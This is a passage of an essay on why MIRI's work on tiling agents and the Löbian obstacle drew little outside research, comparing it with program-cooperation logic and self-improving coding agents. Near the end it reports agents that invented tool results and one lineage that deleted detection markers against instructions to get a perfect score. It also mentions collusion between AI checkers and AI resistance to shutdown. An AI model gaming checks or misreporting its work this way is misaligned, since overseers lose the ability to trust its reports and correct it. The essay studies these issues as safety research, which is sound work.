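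A simple strategy for programs that can read each other's code is to cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. But then a single extra space in the code ends the cooperation. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that would cooperate without being identical and that no defector could exploit.

*Math for AI safety* presents their simplest example, FairBot, in detail. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if and only if there is one. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

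1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves φ.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, which makes φ true.
4. Peano arithmetic can verify all this from the source code, so it proves □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves φ.

So both programs find their proofs and cooperate. If what Peano arithmetic proves about the programs is true, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so a program that defects gains nothing from meeting FairBot.

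Löb's theorem helps the two FairBots for the same reason that it obstructs the parent. The parent needs the soundness schema for every action, including harmful ones, whereas the FairBots need □φ → φ for only one sentence φ. Their code makes φ true if it is provable, and a proof of φ is the desired result.

The logic in this part of MIRI's research is no easier than in the tiling papers, and it includes more provability logic. It also uses theories of different strengths. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why PrudentBot, another of the 2014 programs, needs them. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that a search in Peano arithmetic will fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove that without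 proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot does this part of its reasoning in a stronger theory.

FairBot as described has no limit on its proof search and might run forever. Andrew Critch's 2016 version of Löb's theorem, which he proved while at MIRI, covers proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k symbols will also cooperate if k is large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019.

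In 2022 Critch and two AI researchers at Berkeley, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, wrote another paper on such programs, which included a list of open problems. Critch had worked at MIRI, so the paper is at best a partial example of outside work. Duclaux and colleagues, who solved one of the listed problems, are a clear example. They are from ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and other institutions, and none of them lists a MIRI affiliation.

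The problem is about two programs that both search for proofs of up to k symbols. DupocBot, a FairBot with a length limit, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Nobody had been able to prove what would happen when the two played each other.

Duclaux and colleagues had the programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, C for "cooperate" and D for "defect". Another axiom specifies that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but leaves open which is which. Nothing in the theory distinguishes C from D, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns the sentence that DupocBot tries to prove into the one that CupodBot tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would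 defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate. This is impossible because the theory proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

Some matches lack such a neat solution because they depend on how long a proof the theory needs to show that it contains no contradiction of up to n symbols, which is an open question in mathematical logic. Outsiders were therefore willing to work on problems at least as technical as any in the tiling papers. Duclaux and colleagues had a practical reason to do so, since many proposals for controlling AI systems rely on one system checking another and would fail if the two secretly cooperated.

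Other researchers studied the same question without using the logic. They study programs that run their opponent's code to see what it does, but have a small chance of acting without running it, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. *Math for AI safety* cites a 2025 paper by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on which results such programs can achieve, and notes that supporters consider this approach more robust than proof search and easier to think about. This is some evidence that the logic put people off.

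Even so, outsiders have done more with cooperation than with tiling, although most of their work on the proof-based version is recent. The difficulty of the logic therefore can't fully explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because Barasz and colleagues were offering a new answer to a question that already interested game theorists. Moshe Tennenholtz had published an influential paper in 2004 on programs that read each other's code.

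### AI systems that write the proofs

Abram Demski, who was still working on tiling, complained in an online discussion that AI models did more harm than good in this kind of research because they produced answers that only looked right and made up proofs that were wrong. He thought models could be useful for tiling if this were fixed.

A proof assistant deals with much of this problem because it rejects any proof with a mistake or a gap, but writing proofs in the necessary detail used to be slow even for experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a specialist in software verification, describes an early stage at which Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complicated steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. The scale then grew quickly. *AutoformBot*, published by Meta in May 2026, describes a system of thousands of AI agents that translated material from 26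 mathematics textbooks into more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other items in the proof assistant Lean. Demski's complaint about invented proofs no longer applies to systems like this one.

The tools also work on logic close to MIRI's. Lean users can build on the Foundation library, which covers incompleteness and provability logic, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, from 2026, contains computer-checked results for matches among nine FairBot-style programs. People wrote the original proofs, and an AI system proved 40 of the 45 results again without help.

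For their later paper, Duclaux and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's models write most of about 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. The researchers chose the definitions, the statements to prove and the overall structure. Lean checked every proof, so they could ignore where each one came from. They also mention another Lean library, by A. M. Berns, that covers the original programs of 2014. Many more than 20 people could presumably take on a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's today.

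By early December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published an AI-written or computer-checked proof about tiling agents. The tools for this are new enough that such work may be under way, so its absence is only weak evidence that the difficulty of writing proofs was never the main problem. Better evidence comes from 2015, when MIRI's researchers already had working constructions, with proofs, but could not agree on what a better one should do. Even when a proof assistant confirms that an agent design meets a definition of trustworthiness, people still have to decide whether the definition is any good.

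Demski thought that tiling needed new concepts as well as new theorems, but that people often find new concepts while proving things. If he is right, making proofs easier to produce could help with both. The other person in the discussion was more doubtful that AI would find good ways to represent ideas formally. The work on cooperation didn't depend on who was right, because whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot was already an exact question when the AI agents started on the proofs. Many of the open questions about tiling have not yet been stated that exactly.

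## A problem no established field recognised, published outside its journals

Researchers usually work on problems their own field recognises as open. The Löbian obstacle touches mathematical logic, software verification, machine learning and decision theory, but a specialist in any of these could reasonably have thought that the answer was already known or that the problem belonged to another field. MIRI also circulated much of its work as technical reports and forum posts, which specialists had little reason to read. If these were the main barriers, outsiders should have responded more to MIRI's refereed papers than to its drafts, and more to questions their fields already recognised than to unfamiliar ones.

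### How the problem looked to specialists

To a logician, the obstacle is a familiar consequence of Löb's theorem. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview conducted by MIRI's then executive director, Fallenstein placed the theorem in a family of classic results that rely on diagonalization. Others are Alfred Tarski's theorem that a powerful formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, Alan Turing's halting problem, and Georg Cantor's proof that infinite sets come in different sizes. Logicians don't expect anyone to overcome these results. But Löb's theorem rules out only one argument by which a parent agent might approve its successor. MIRI wanted to know which agents could manage without that argument, and which of those would also avoid faults such as the procrastination paradox. The theorem doesn't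 answer either question.

People who verify software prove that programs do what their specifications require. They trust only a small part of a large system, such as the few thousand lines of a proof assistant that check every proof. They would naturally advise the designers of a self-modifying AI to keep the checker fixed and let everything else change. Muehlhauser put a similar idea to Fallenstein, citing flight-control software, in which engineers formally verify only the critical parts. Fallenstein expected an advanced AI to prove theorems about all its parts, though only modest ones about some of them. It might prove, for example, that its image-processing program always finishes within a certain number of steps.

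This surprised Muehlhauser, because verification scales badly and people need many hours to write a correct specification. Fallenstein answered that a future AI would be smarter and would not tire of menial steps, and that its designers might give it intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. Whether or not that is realistic, Fallenstein and Kumar later explained with their self-replacing operating system that a fixed checker works only until someone wants to change it.

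Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of the October 2013 discussion, has a good example of a verifier's reading, though of a different problem. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps a working shutdown button through all its modifications. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested modelling the agent as a machine that regularly reads a 0 or a 1 and must stop soon after it reads a 1. He was certain verifiers had already solved minor variations of this. Yudkowsky objected that Steinhardt was describing the machine the agent runs on, and that the agent would build itself a new machine without the button as soon as it could. He wanted an agent that has a goal, could reach it better by staying on, and still lets people switch it off. Steinhardt agreed this was a harder problem but thought other problems had to come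 first.

Machine-learning researchers could object that the obstacle depends on an assumption about proofs that does not hold for their systems. Steinhardt had commented elsewhere that he would approach stable self-modification with martingales, a tool from probability theory, before trying logic. Martingales can bound the total chance of failure over a very long time, even if every step involves some chance. Suppose a measure of risk starts at 0.01, never falls below zero and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance that it ever reaches 1 is then at most 1%, however many steps there are.

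Fallenstein accepted that this was more flexible than limiting the risk of each step separately. (For a billion rewrites and a 99% chance of overall success, it would be enough to keep each risk below one in 100 billion.) The martingale shows how small risks add up over many rewrites, but someone still has to establish that a given rewrite doesn't raise the risk. Fallenstein saw no way to do this by testing, because the question is how the system will behave once it is far more capable, and nobody can simulate that in advance.

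Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if its later choices will agree with what it wants now. In the standard example of inconsistency, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. An agent with fixed preferences that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability has no such conflict in ordinary problems, so it seems able to trust its later self. The usual proof of this assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, including what its later self will conclude. The parent agent in MIRI's problem lacks this knowledge. It has the same goal as its successor and doubts only whether the successor's reasoning is correct.

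Some specialists questioned the premise before they reached these technical points. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation at MIT about a type theory (a kind of formal system that many proof assistants use) that might have been able to reason about itself. The discussion soon turned to why anyone would want an AI to keep its goals when it modified itself.

### A proof for every modification

Steinhardt and Fallenstein also argued about the obstacle in the comments under a LessWrong post. In *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Muehlhauser (2013) claimed that useful ideas often go undiscovered for decades after the necessary tools exist. One of his examples was Christiano's work on assigning probabilities to sentences that mention those same probabilities, which appeared in 2013 but built on ideas from the 1940s. One explanation he gave was that some kinds of progress are valuable only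 to people with unusual views.

Steinhardt thought research was too efficient to leave many easy results unclaimed. Other people had already had almost every promising idea he came up with, and he had made progress mainly where a problem needed a rare combination of tools. He believed that MIRI found easy results because it misunderstood the context of its work, and he gave the Löbian obstacle as an example. People predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. Program analysts routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can decide such facts for every program.

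Christiano replied that nobody yet had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People's ability to reason this way showed that such a framework might exist, but didn't provide one. Fallenstein thought the program analysis example missed the point, and referred Steinhardt to the interview with Muehlhauser.

Steinhardt then described how an AI might modify itself safely. Before replacing its procedure for choosing actions, the AI must verify that, after some point, the new procedure will always give higher utility than the old one would have. This is probably impossible to decide for arbitrary procedures, but the AI can choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide possible world states into finitely many groups and work out which groups could lead to which. If it errs only by including too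 many transitions, it can then check every case in a finite diagram.

More generally, Steinhardt suggested that the AI accept a modification only if it comes with a proof of safety. The AI would have to reject some safe modifications that can't be proved safe, but he didn't think this was a serious restriction. He agreed that the AI could not approve a successor merely because the successor acts only on proofs. But he thought MIRI should have looked for a better strategy instead of developing a whole branch of logic to rescue this naive one.

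Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from the requirement that the AI prove every modification safe. The difficulty was that the AI seems unable to prove the safety of the modifications MIRI most wants it to make, not that some safe modifications have no proof. Steinhardt's confidence in his own design shows why. He expects the AI to stay safe because it accepts only modifications it has proved safe, and he assumes that whatever it proves safe is safe. To approve a successor with the same design, the AI would have to make the same assumption, which is the soundness schema.

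Fallenstein explained why the AI needs such a general argument by imagining a series of a million AIs, each of which designs the next. The original programmers cannot study the millionth, because a much smarter AI will design it on principles they don't understand. They can only argue that each AI in the series builds safe successors, and the first AI, which isn't much smarter than they are, has to argue in the same way. Steinhardt's finite diagram doesn't help here, because drawing it requires knowing in some detail what the next program will do.

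Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason the way Fallenstein described, but he said his real objection was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, while all the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein replied that toy models were the closest thing to an example, because nobody could write down a general AI, let alone a self-rewriting one that runs into the obstacle. They left most of the technical points until Steinhardt could talk to Christiano in person.

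A participant in the same discussion proposed an example of the kind Steinhardt wanted. An AI with a robotic arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module, assumed to be bug-free, blocks any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite all its code, including the module, but only if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would block the AI from replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one and, if not, whether it would block the changes the AI needs to become much better at baking.

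The module could approve the new sorting method by comparing it with the old one, since both put a list in the same order and the AI would otherwise behave as before. A cleverer planner is harder to approve because it will propose actions that the old planner would never have considered. The module would have to rely on its own later verdicts about those actions. If it reaches those verdicts by proof, it needs the soundness schema, so the example contains the Löbian obstacle. An engineer who would build the module another way has no reason to find the example troubling.

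The exchange is good evidence that people found the problem statement hard to follow. Steinhardt knew both machine learning and verification, and he had discussed the obstacle at length with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Yet the alternative he proposed to MIRI's research was the idea that research had started from. This may be partly because he had only skimmed the tiling paper, as he admitted in October 2013. But a clearer statement would probably not have won him over, because he still wanted concrete examples after Fallenstein had explained where the difficulty lay. Another participant said that if experts ignored MIRI's insight, MIRI had either failed to communicate it or overestimated its value, and thought the second more likely. Both could be true, and Steinhardt's comments give some support to each.

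### Why MIRI chose this problem

MIRI's researchers gave different reasons for working on the obstacle, which can't have helped attract outside work. Fallenstein thought that a safe self-improving AI would probably use something very like formal proof when it rewrote itself, so the obstacle had a decent chance of mattering in practice. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky thought that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI, or might have some simple, unnoticed solution. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", and because he found it extremely difficult to separate out any part of the larger subject for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle, and had taken this to mean that it was a small one that MIRI expected to overcome without much trouble.

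MIRI picked the Löbian obstacle partly because it seemed easy to share with outside researchers. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presented the draft as the second in a series on open problems. Participants in the October discussion disagreed about how much more MIRI had to do. Dario Amodei thought that if MIRI explained in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, capable people would work out the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to do 80% of the research himself before anyone else would do the remaining 20%. Steinhardt agreed that doing that much would attract more people, since many academics would accept the chance to publish a paper with little work. For the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky put MIRI's share closer to 50%, because he and Herreshoff had first checked that they couldn't easily finish the job themselves.

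Yudkowsky still cared most about stating problems well in 2016, when he wrote that the main benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". Soares published these remarks with his own replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Yudkowsky's example was an old joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. Stuart Armstrong then proposed "utility indifference", a way to make an agent not care whether anyone switches it off. The original proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky considered it real progress because it turned the joke into a research problem. He expected researchers to solve this problem first for agents with unlimited computing power, and only much later for actual machine-learning systems.

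By this standard, the tiling papers were a partial success. They showed exactly why the obvious argument for trusting a successor fails. But after the waterfalls and parametric polymorphism got around that failure, MIRI never stated as precisely what was still missing. A reader who understood the papers could easily have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

### Papers, workshops and recruits

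MIRI chose not to organise its research around academic publication. In an online discussion in late 2016, Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, argued that a nonprofit could do research that didn't fit companies' profit motive or the pressure on academics to publish. He thought it would be a mistake to recreate that pressure inside MIRI. He still expected MIRI to publish more at leading conferences, and he thought logical induction was useful in itself and likely to lead to academic collaborations.

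Of the work MIRI had sent to Open Philanthropy, Bensinger described only one paper as written for academics. It was about the grain of truth problem from game theory. Players who are learning about each other can make good predictions if each gives some probability to the strategy the others are using. The problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this holds. Open Philanthropy left this paper out of its review. Soares had estimated at least a 40% chance that external reviewers would call it good, while his highest estimate for any paper they did review was 25%.

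Some of the research on successors did appear in the refereed literature. Model polymorphism was peer reviewed for a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014, as Soares pointed out in response to an adviser who thought it never had been. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper appeared in the proceedings of the Interactive Theorem Proving conference. But the original draft, the *Vingean Reflection* survey and Demski's account of the open problems came out as reports or online posts.

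Publishing in an established field could also hide the original question. The HOL paper kept the example of a self-replacing operating system, so Soares slightly overstated the case when he recalled that it left out the AI motivation entirely. But a verification researcher could read the paper as a contribution to proof assistants without learning why MIRI cared about successors.

Philosophers were another possible audience, but MIRI found it very hard to write for them. In a comment under *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, MIRI described trying to pay a philosopher $20,000 to write up its results in decision theory. The *Philosopher's Annual*, a selection of the year's best papers, had twice chosen this person's work on the subject, but the job still proved too much work. Decision theory already had an audience that would recognise the questions, whereas MIRI would have had to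 create one for the Löbian obstacle.

Long conversations did not always help either. When MIRI put part of the unfavourable 2016 review down to a lack of understanding, a critic objected that this made MIRI seem more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Soares replied that midway through the review, Daniel Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and knew the field well, had written down his understanding of MIRI's ideas. In many places it was quite different from what Soares had meant, and Soares blamed himself for not checking earlier. He also noted that understanding existing alignment research could take the equivalent of several university courses, and that there were no textbooks for it.

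The people MIRI did reach tended to join it. When Muehlhauser interviewed Fallenstein in August 2013, Fallenstein was modelling human and animal behaviour mathematically at Bristol University and had attended two MIRI workshops. Fallenstein then joined MIRI's staff and co-wrote several of the main papers on successors. Kumar became a MIRI research associate. By 2016 MIRI had an intern working on reflection in a different kind of formal language and was advertising a full-time job on the subject.

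This was close to what Yudkowsky had intended. At a meeting Holden Karnofsky called in October 2013, Yudkowsky said that MIRI was trying to gather people who would do the research, more than people who would influence others. Karnofsky thought safe AI was too hard a problem for a small team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and that it needed a field like string theory. If Fallenstein had stayed in Bristol and proved the same theorems there, without becoming a regular collaborator, the theorems would count as outside work.

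### Whether refereeing or secrecy mattered

MIRI had long had doubts about doing all its research in public. One reason, which Muehlhauser mentioned in October 2013, was that someone might use knowledge about safe AI to build general AI sooner. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of not disclosing its research by default, and it later ended its technical programme. These changes could have hurt a subject that depended so heavily on MIRI, by leaving outsiders with fewer new results to respond to and eventually no research staff there to work with.

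The record doesn't show that the policy had a clear effect. Of the seven works known to cite the 2013 draft, three date from 2013 to 2016 and four from 2024 to 2026. Each period contains one of the two outside extensions, and Ahrenbach seems to have done much of his work in 2019, after the policy began. The policy may have contributed to the gap between 2016 and 2024, but the gap began before it, and seven works are too few to show a trend. The policy cannot explain why outsiders did so little in the first five years, when the papers and the research forum were open to everyone. The tiling papers stayed public afterwards.

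There is little sign that refereeing made a difference. Weaver and Ahrenbach both responded to the unrefereed draft, and no recorded outside extension builds on either refereed paper. This evidence is limited, because a search for works that cite the draft will find people who read it. But Weaver wrote his paper within months of the draft's release, so the lack of a journal article did not stop him. The two surveys that list Fallenstein and Kumar's refereed paper also list the *Vingean Reflection* report, which was not refereed.

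Whether a field already recognised the question seems to have mattered more than how MIRI published. Jan Leike, the first author of the paper on the grain of truth problem in game theory, came from outside MIRI. Outsiders have also done more with MIRI's results on cooperation between programs than with tiling agents. Those results answered a question that game theorists were already asking, although game theory may also have attracted people because its problems are easier to pose exactly.

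Few outsiders scrutinised MIRI's work even when it was open. In a later online discussion of the non-disclosure policy, one commenter doubted that anyone had checked the research substantially more before 2018 than afterwards. The commenter said that most academics and companies had taken no interest, apart from a few people from LessWrong, such as Christiano, Armstrong and Wei Dai. By the same account, Christiano and Dai mostly said that they didn't see why MIRI's approach would work, and they were unlikely to be able to prove that it would fail. Open Philanthropy's review was more thorough, and one of its reviewers found errors in a proof, but the review took place only because a funder had asked for it. If the commenter is right, MIRI lost little outside criticism through the policy, because it had been getting so little.

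## No benchmark and few small subproblems

A researcher can join a field without knowing anyone in it if the field has a target to measure work against, partial results that count as progress, and tasks that take a few months. In machine learning, benchmarks provide all three. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so a student can download one, try a new method and publish a higher score without asking anyone whether the result matters.

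Tiling agents had no benchmark. If that kept outsiders away, a version of the problem with one should have attracted far more work, and outsiders should also have worked on the parts of the original problem that MIRI stated precisely enough for anyone to recognise an answer.

### What a newcomer could have worked on

The tiling papers gave newcomers no benchmark to improve on. A researcher can publish a coding agent that solves 45% of a set of test problems when the previous best solved 30%, but an agent design that almost gets around Löb's theorem may be worthless, as several of the early repairs were.

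Impossibility results counted as partial progress. For example, the theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong saved researchers from looking for a better condition to put into the waterfall's axioms. But a newcomer who wanted to prove something similar had to know which designs MIRI's researchers still took seriously, and little of that had been published.

The open problems in MIRI's papers were mostly large. The technical agenda lists the whole Löbian obstacle as one problem and logical uncertainty, which could occupy an entire research field, as another. Demski's imitation, notebook and suicide problems of 2015 were smaller, and a researcher could work out how a given design would do on each. They were the closest thing to a shared benchmark, but the people who discussed them disagreed about the right answers.

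### Scoring the constructions

Taken together, MIRI's papers ask for an agent design with five properties:

- **No loss of strength.** The line of successors can go on forever, and their theories never fall below a fixed minimum.
- **Soundness.** The theories prove only true statements about the ordinary whole numbers.
- **No procrastination.** The agent does not leave a job to its successors forever.
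- **Cleverer successors.** The agent can approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict.
- **Uncertain environments.** The design still works when the agent has only probabilities for what its actions will cause.

| Construction | No loss of strength | Soundness | No procrastination | Cleverer successors | Uncertain environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stack of theories | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
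| Marcello's waterfall | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Weaver's layers of assertibility | Yes | Only if the κs are infinitely large | Apparently not | Yes | Not covered |

Some of this progress is easy to rank, since the consistency waterfall is better than Marcello's waterfall on two properties and worse on none. But the table leaves out what each design gave up for its improvements. Marcello's waterfall gained endless successors but lost soundness. The theorem about infinite series of theories makes some such tradeoff unavoidable, so a designer who wants both endless successors and soundness has to limit how far each theory trusts the next. An agent using the consistency waterfall can't trust its successors to achieve something by an unspecified date, and the guarantee in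 model polymorphism loses one step with each generation.

All the constructions meet the requirement on cleverer successors because their designers built it in. The parent checks only the rule by which the successor accepts proofs, so the successor's skill at finding them doesn't matter. A successor that reasons from stronger axioms is a harder case, since the parent needs a separate reason to think those axioms true. The constructions have the most room to improve in uncertain environments. Fallenstein and Soares's agents compare expected utilities, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their own extension to probabilistic environments as very crude. These agents can be uncertain about the world, but they handle logic and mathematics only by proof.

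By 2015, two designs shared the top score, and a newcomer could beat them only by moving on to probabilities. The researchers who knew the designs best were dissatisfied with both for reasons that the five properties did not cover. A newcomer could have invented a third design with the same score without being able to tell whether it was an advance.

### How theoretical fields manage without benchmarks

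Many theoretical fields have never had a benchmark. One is computational complexity, which studies how much work a problem requires. Its central question, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it is still open. But in 1972 Richard Karp showed that a fast method for any one of 21 familiar problems, including some in scheduling and packing, would give a fast method for the others. Researchers have since added many more problems to the list. A student can finish one of these additions, and a referee can check it, without anyone first settling P versus NP.

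Research on cooperation between programs had a modest supply of subproblems in a published list of open problems, from which Duclaux and colleagues took theirs.

Tiling had at least one question of the same kind, about passing from separate cases to a general statement, which Weaver answered. The question had a yes-or-no answer, and a logician could work on it without any opinion about AI. This is the best evidence that smaller and more exact questions would have brought in more outsiders, though Weaver's contact with MIRI weakens that evidence.

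The 2015 paper on reflection in HOL left software for others to build. The task was clear enough, but there is no sign that anyone outside MIRI's circle tried it, perhaps because so few people had the training. This is evidence against the view that outsiders stayed away for lack of well-defined problems.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a useful comparison because researchers have recently turned the idea behind it into something they can test on benchmarks. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that interacts with the outside world by any ordinary method and another that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment and a utility function that accounts for computation time.

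The search part produces a candidate rewrite and looks for a proof that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the search part too. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search and perhaps finding something better later, so the proof shows that making the change now is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality.

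Some of these proofs should be easy. If a rewrite makes one subroutine of the proof search twice as fast and takes negligible time to carry out, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating exact utilities. In other cases no proof exists. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must then ignore the improvement, but argues that this is not worrying because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The Löbian obstacle is a counterexample, because a person who trusts the machine's axioms can accept a successor that the machine cannot. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent.

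The design also lets the machine change its utility function, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. This rule is close to what MIRI wanted from a tiling agent, and it gave experimenters nothing to measure. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible way to implement the Gödel machine until powerful agents based on language models arrived.

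### Replacing the proof with a test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for a proof because, they argue, nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one language model and confuse another. Their system consists of coding agents, each a language model with a program that lets it read, write and run code. The agents rewrite this program but leave the language model unchanged.

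The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. All later agents descend from it by the following procedure:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes a new feature.
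3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better tools for editing parts of files, and they began to make several attempts at a task and let another model choose the best.

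Two control experiments did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding did not feed back into the process, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive, and each agent built on the latest version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best later agent solved 59.5%.

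### The work that followed

Other groups could now compete with the Darwin Gödel Machine directly. Within five months, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia that includes Schmidhuber did so in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025). They tested three systems from the same starting agent, which solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA, which another group had developed at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and their system reached 56.7% in less than half the computing time.

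Wang and colleagues also found a specific fault to correct in the earlier systems, which assumed that an agent with a high benchmark score would produce good descendants. They measured how well each system's criterion for choosing parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On the SWE-bench tasks the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 0.44 for SICA and 0.78 for their own method, which judges an agent by the combined results of its whole line of descent. These figures give more weight to agents that had taken more tests. Without the weighting, they are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.51, so their method's advantage is much smaller.

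In August 2026 Liu, Liu and colleagues, a group in China and Germany, extended this work in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. In the earlier systems, an agent planned each change after looking at one failed attempt at one task. The new method let the agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another line. With a different language model and a starting score of 68.3% on the same 60 tasks, the method of Wang and colleagues reached 73.3% and the new one reached 78.3%. The benchmark had split a large problem into pieces, so one group could improve the choice of parents and another could improve the evidence for each change without consulting the inventors.

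The gains on SWE-bench are small. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks, and between 73.3% and 78.3% it is three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are too expensive to repeat many times, and that the language models may have seen some of the tasks in training. Their method's advantage on the Polyglot tasks was much larger, at 93.2% against 77.9%. They also tested the agents developed on Polyglot on unfamiliar problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the starting agent scored 16.7%. Their agent scored 26.7%, while the one developed by the older method scored 13.3%.

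Other systems also build on this work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents lets the agent edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine as a 2026 paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that also published *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

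In little more than a year, separate groups had rerun, criticised and improved on each other's systems. That had not happened once in eleven years in the known outside work on tiling. The comparison favours the benchmark explanation, but by 2025 the newer research also had language models that could edit their own programs, many researchers already working on coding agents, and companies that wanted better ones. Schmidhuber's design would probably have produced few experiments in 2003 even with a good set of coding tests, because no program of the time could have used them to improve itself.

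### Whether the benchmark replaced the question

A benchmark score shows whether a successor agent, once built, solves more tasks. MIRI asked how a parent agent could know, before building a successor, that the successor would keep the right goals. The researchers who adopted benchmarks were no longer asking that, so the growth of research on coding agents may be weak evidence of how much work a benchmark would have drawn to MIRI's question.

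The Löbian obstacle cannot arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because no agent has to trust its successor. An outer program, which the agents may not edit, contains the benchmark, the archive and the rules for choosing parents, and it selects which successors to keep. This arrangement resembles the simple solution for Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, in which the replacement mechanism is fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, for safety, future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. But they also expect later versions to edit the outer program, and someone would then have to explain why the edited program can still be trusted.

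One of their experiments shows how a successor can score well and still fail at its purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had not run, such as a list of tests that had all passed. Zhang and colleagues set their system to fix this. The agent's program put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, so the same markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating the tool. One line of agents reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the test could no longer detect them. A different agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The cheating occurred even though the agents could not see the checking code, and it was more common when they could.

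Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make a system's faults worse from one generation to the next. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their main experiments, but these used coding agents in sealed environments with few chances to do harm. Moser and colleagues present a series of updates that each raise the test score while the true score falls, which shows that the danger exists even if the agent does not interfere with the test.

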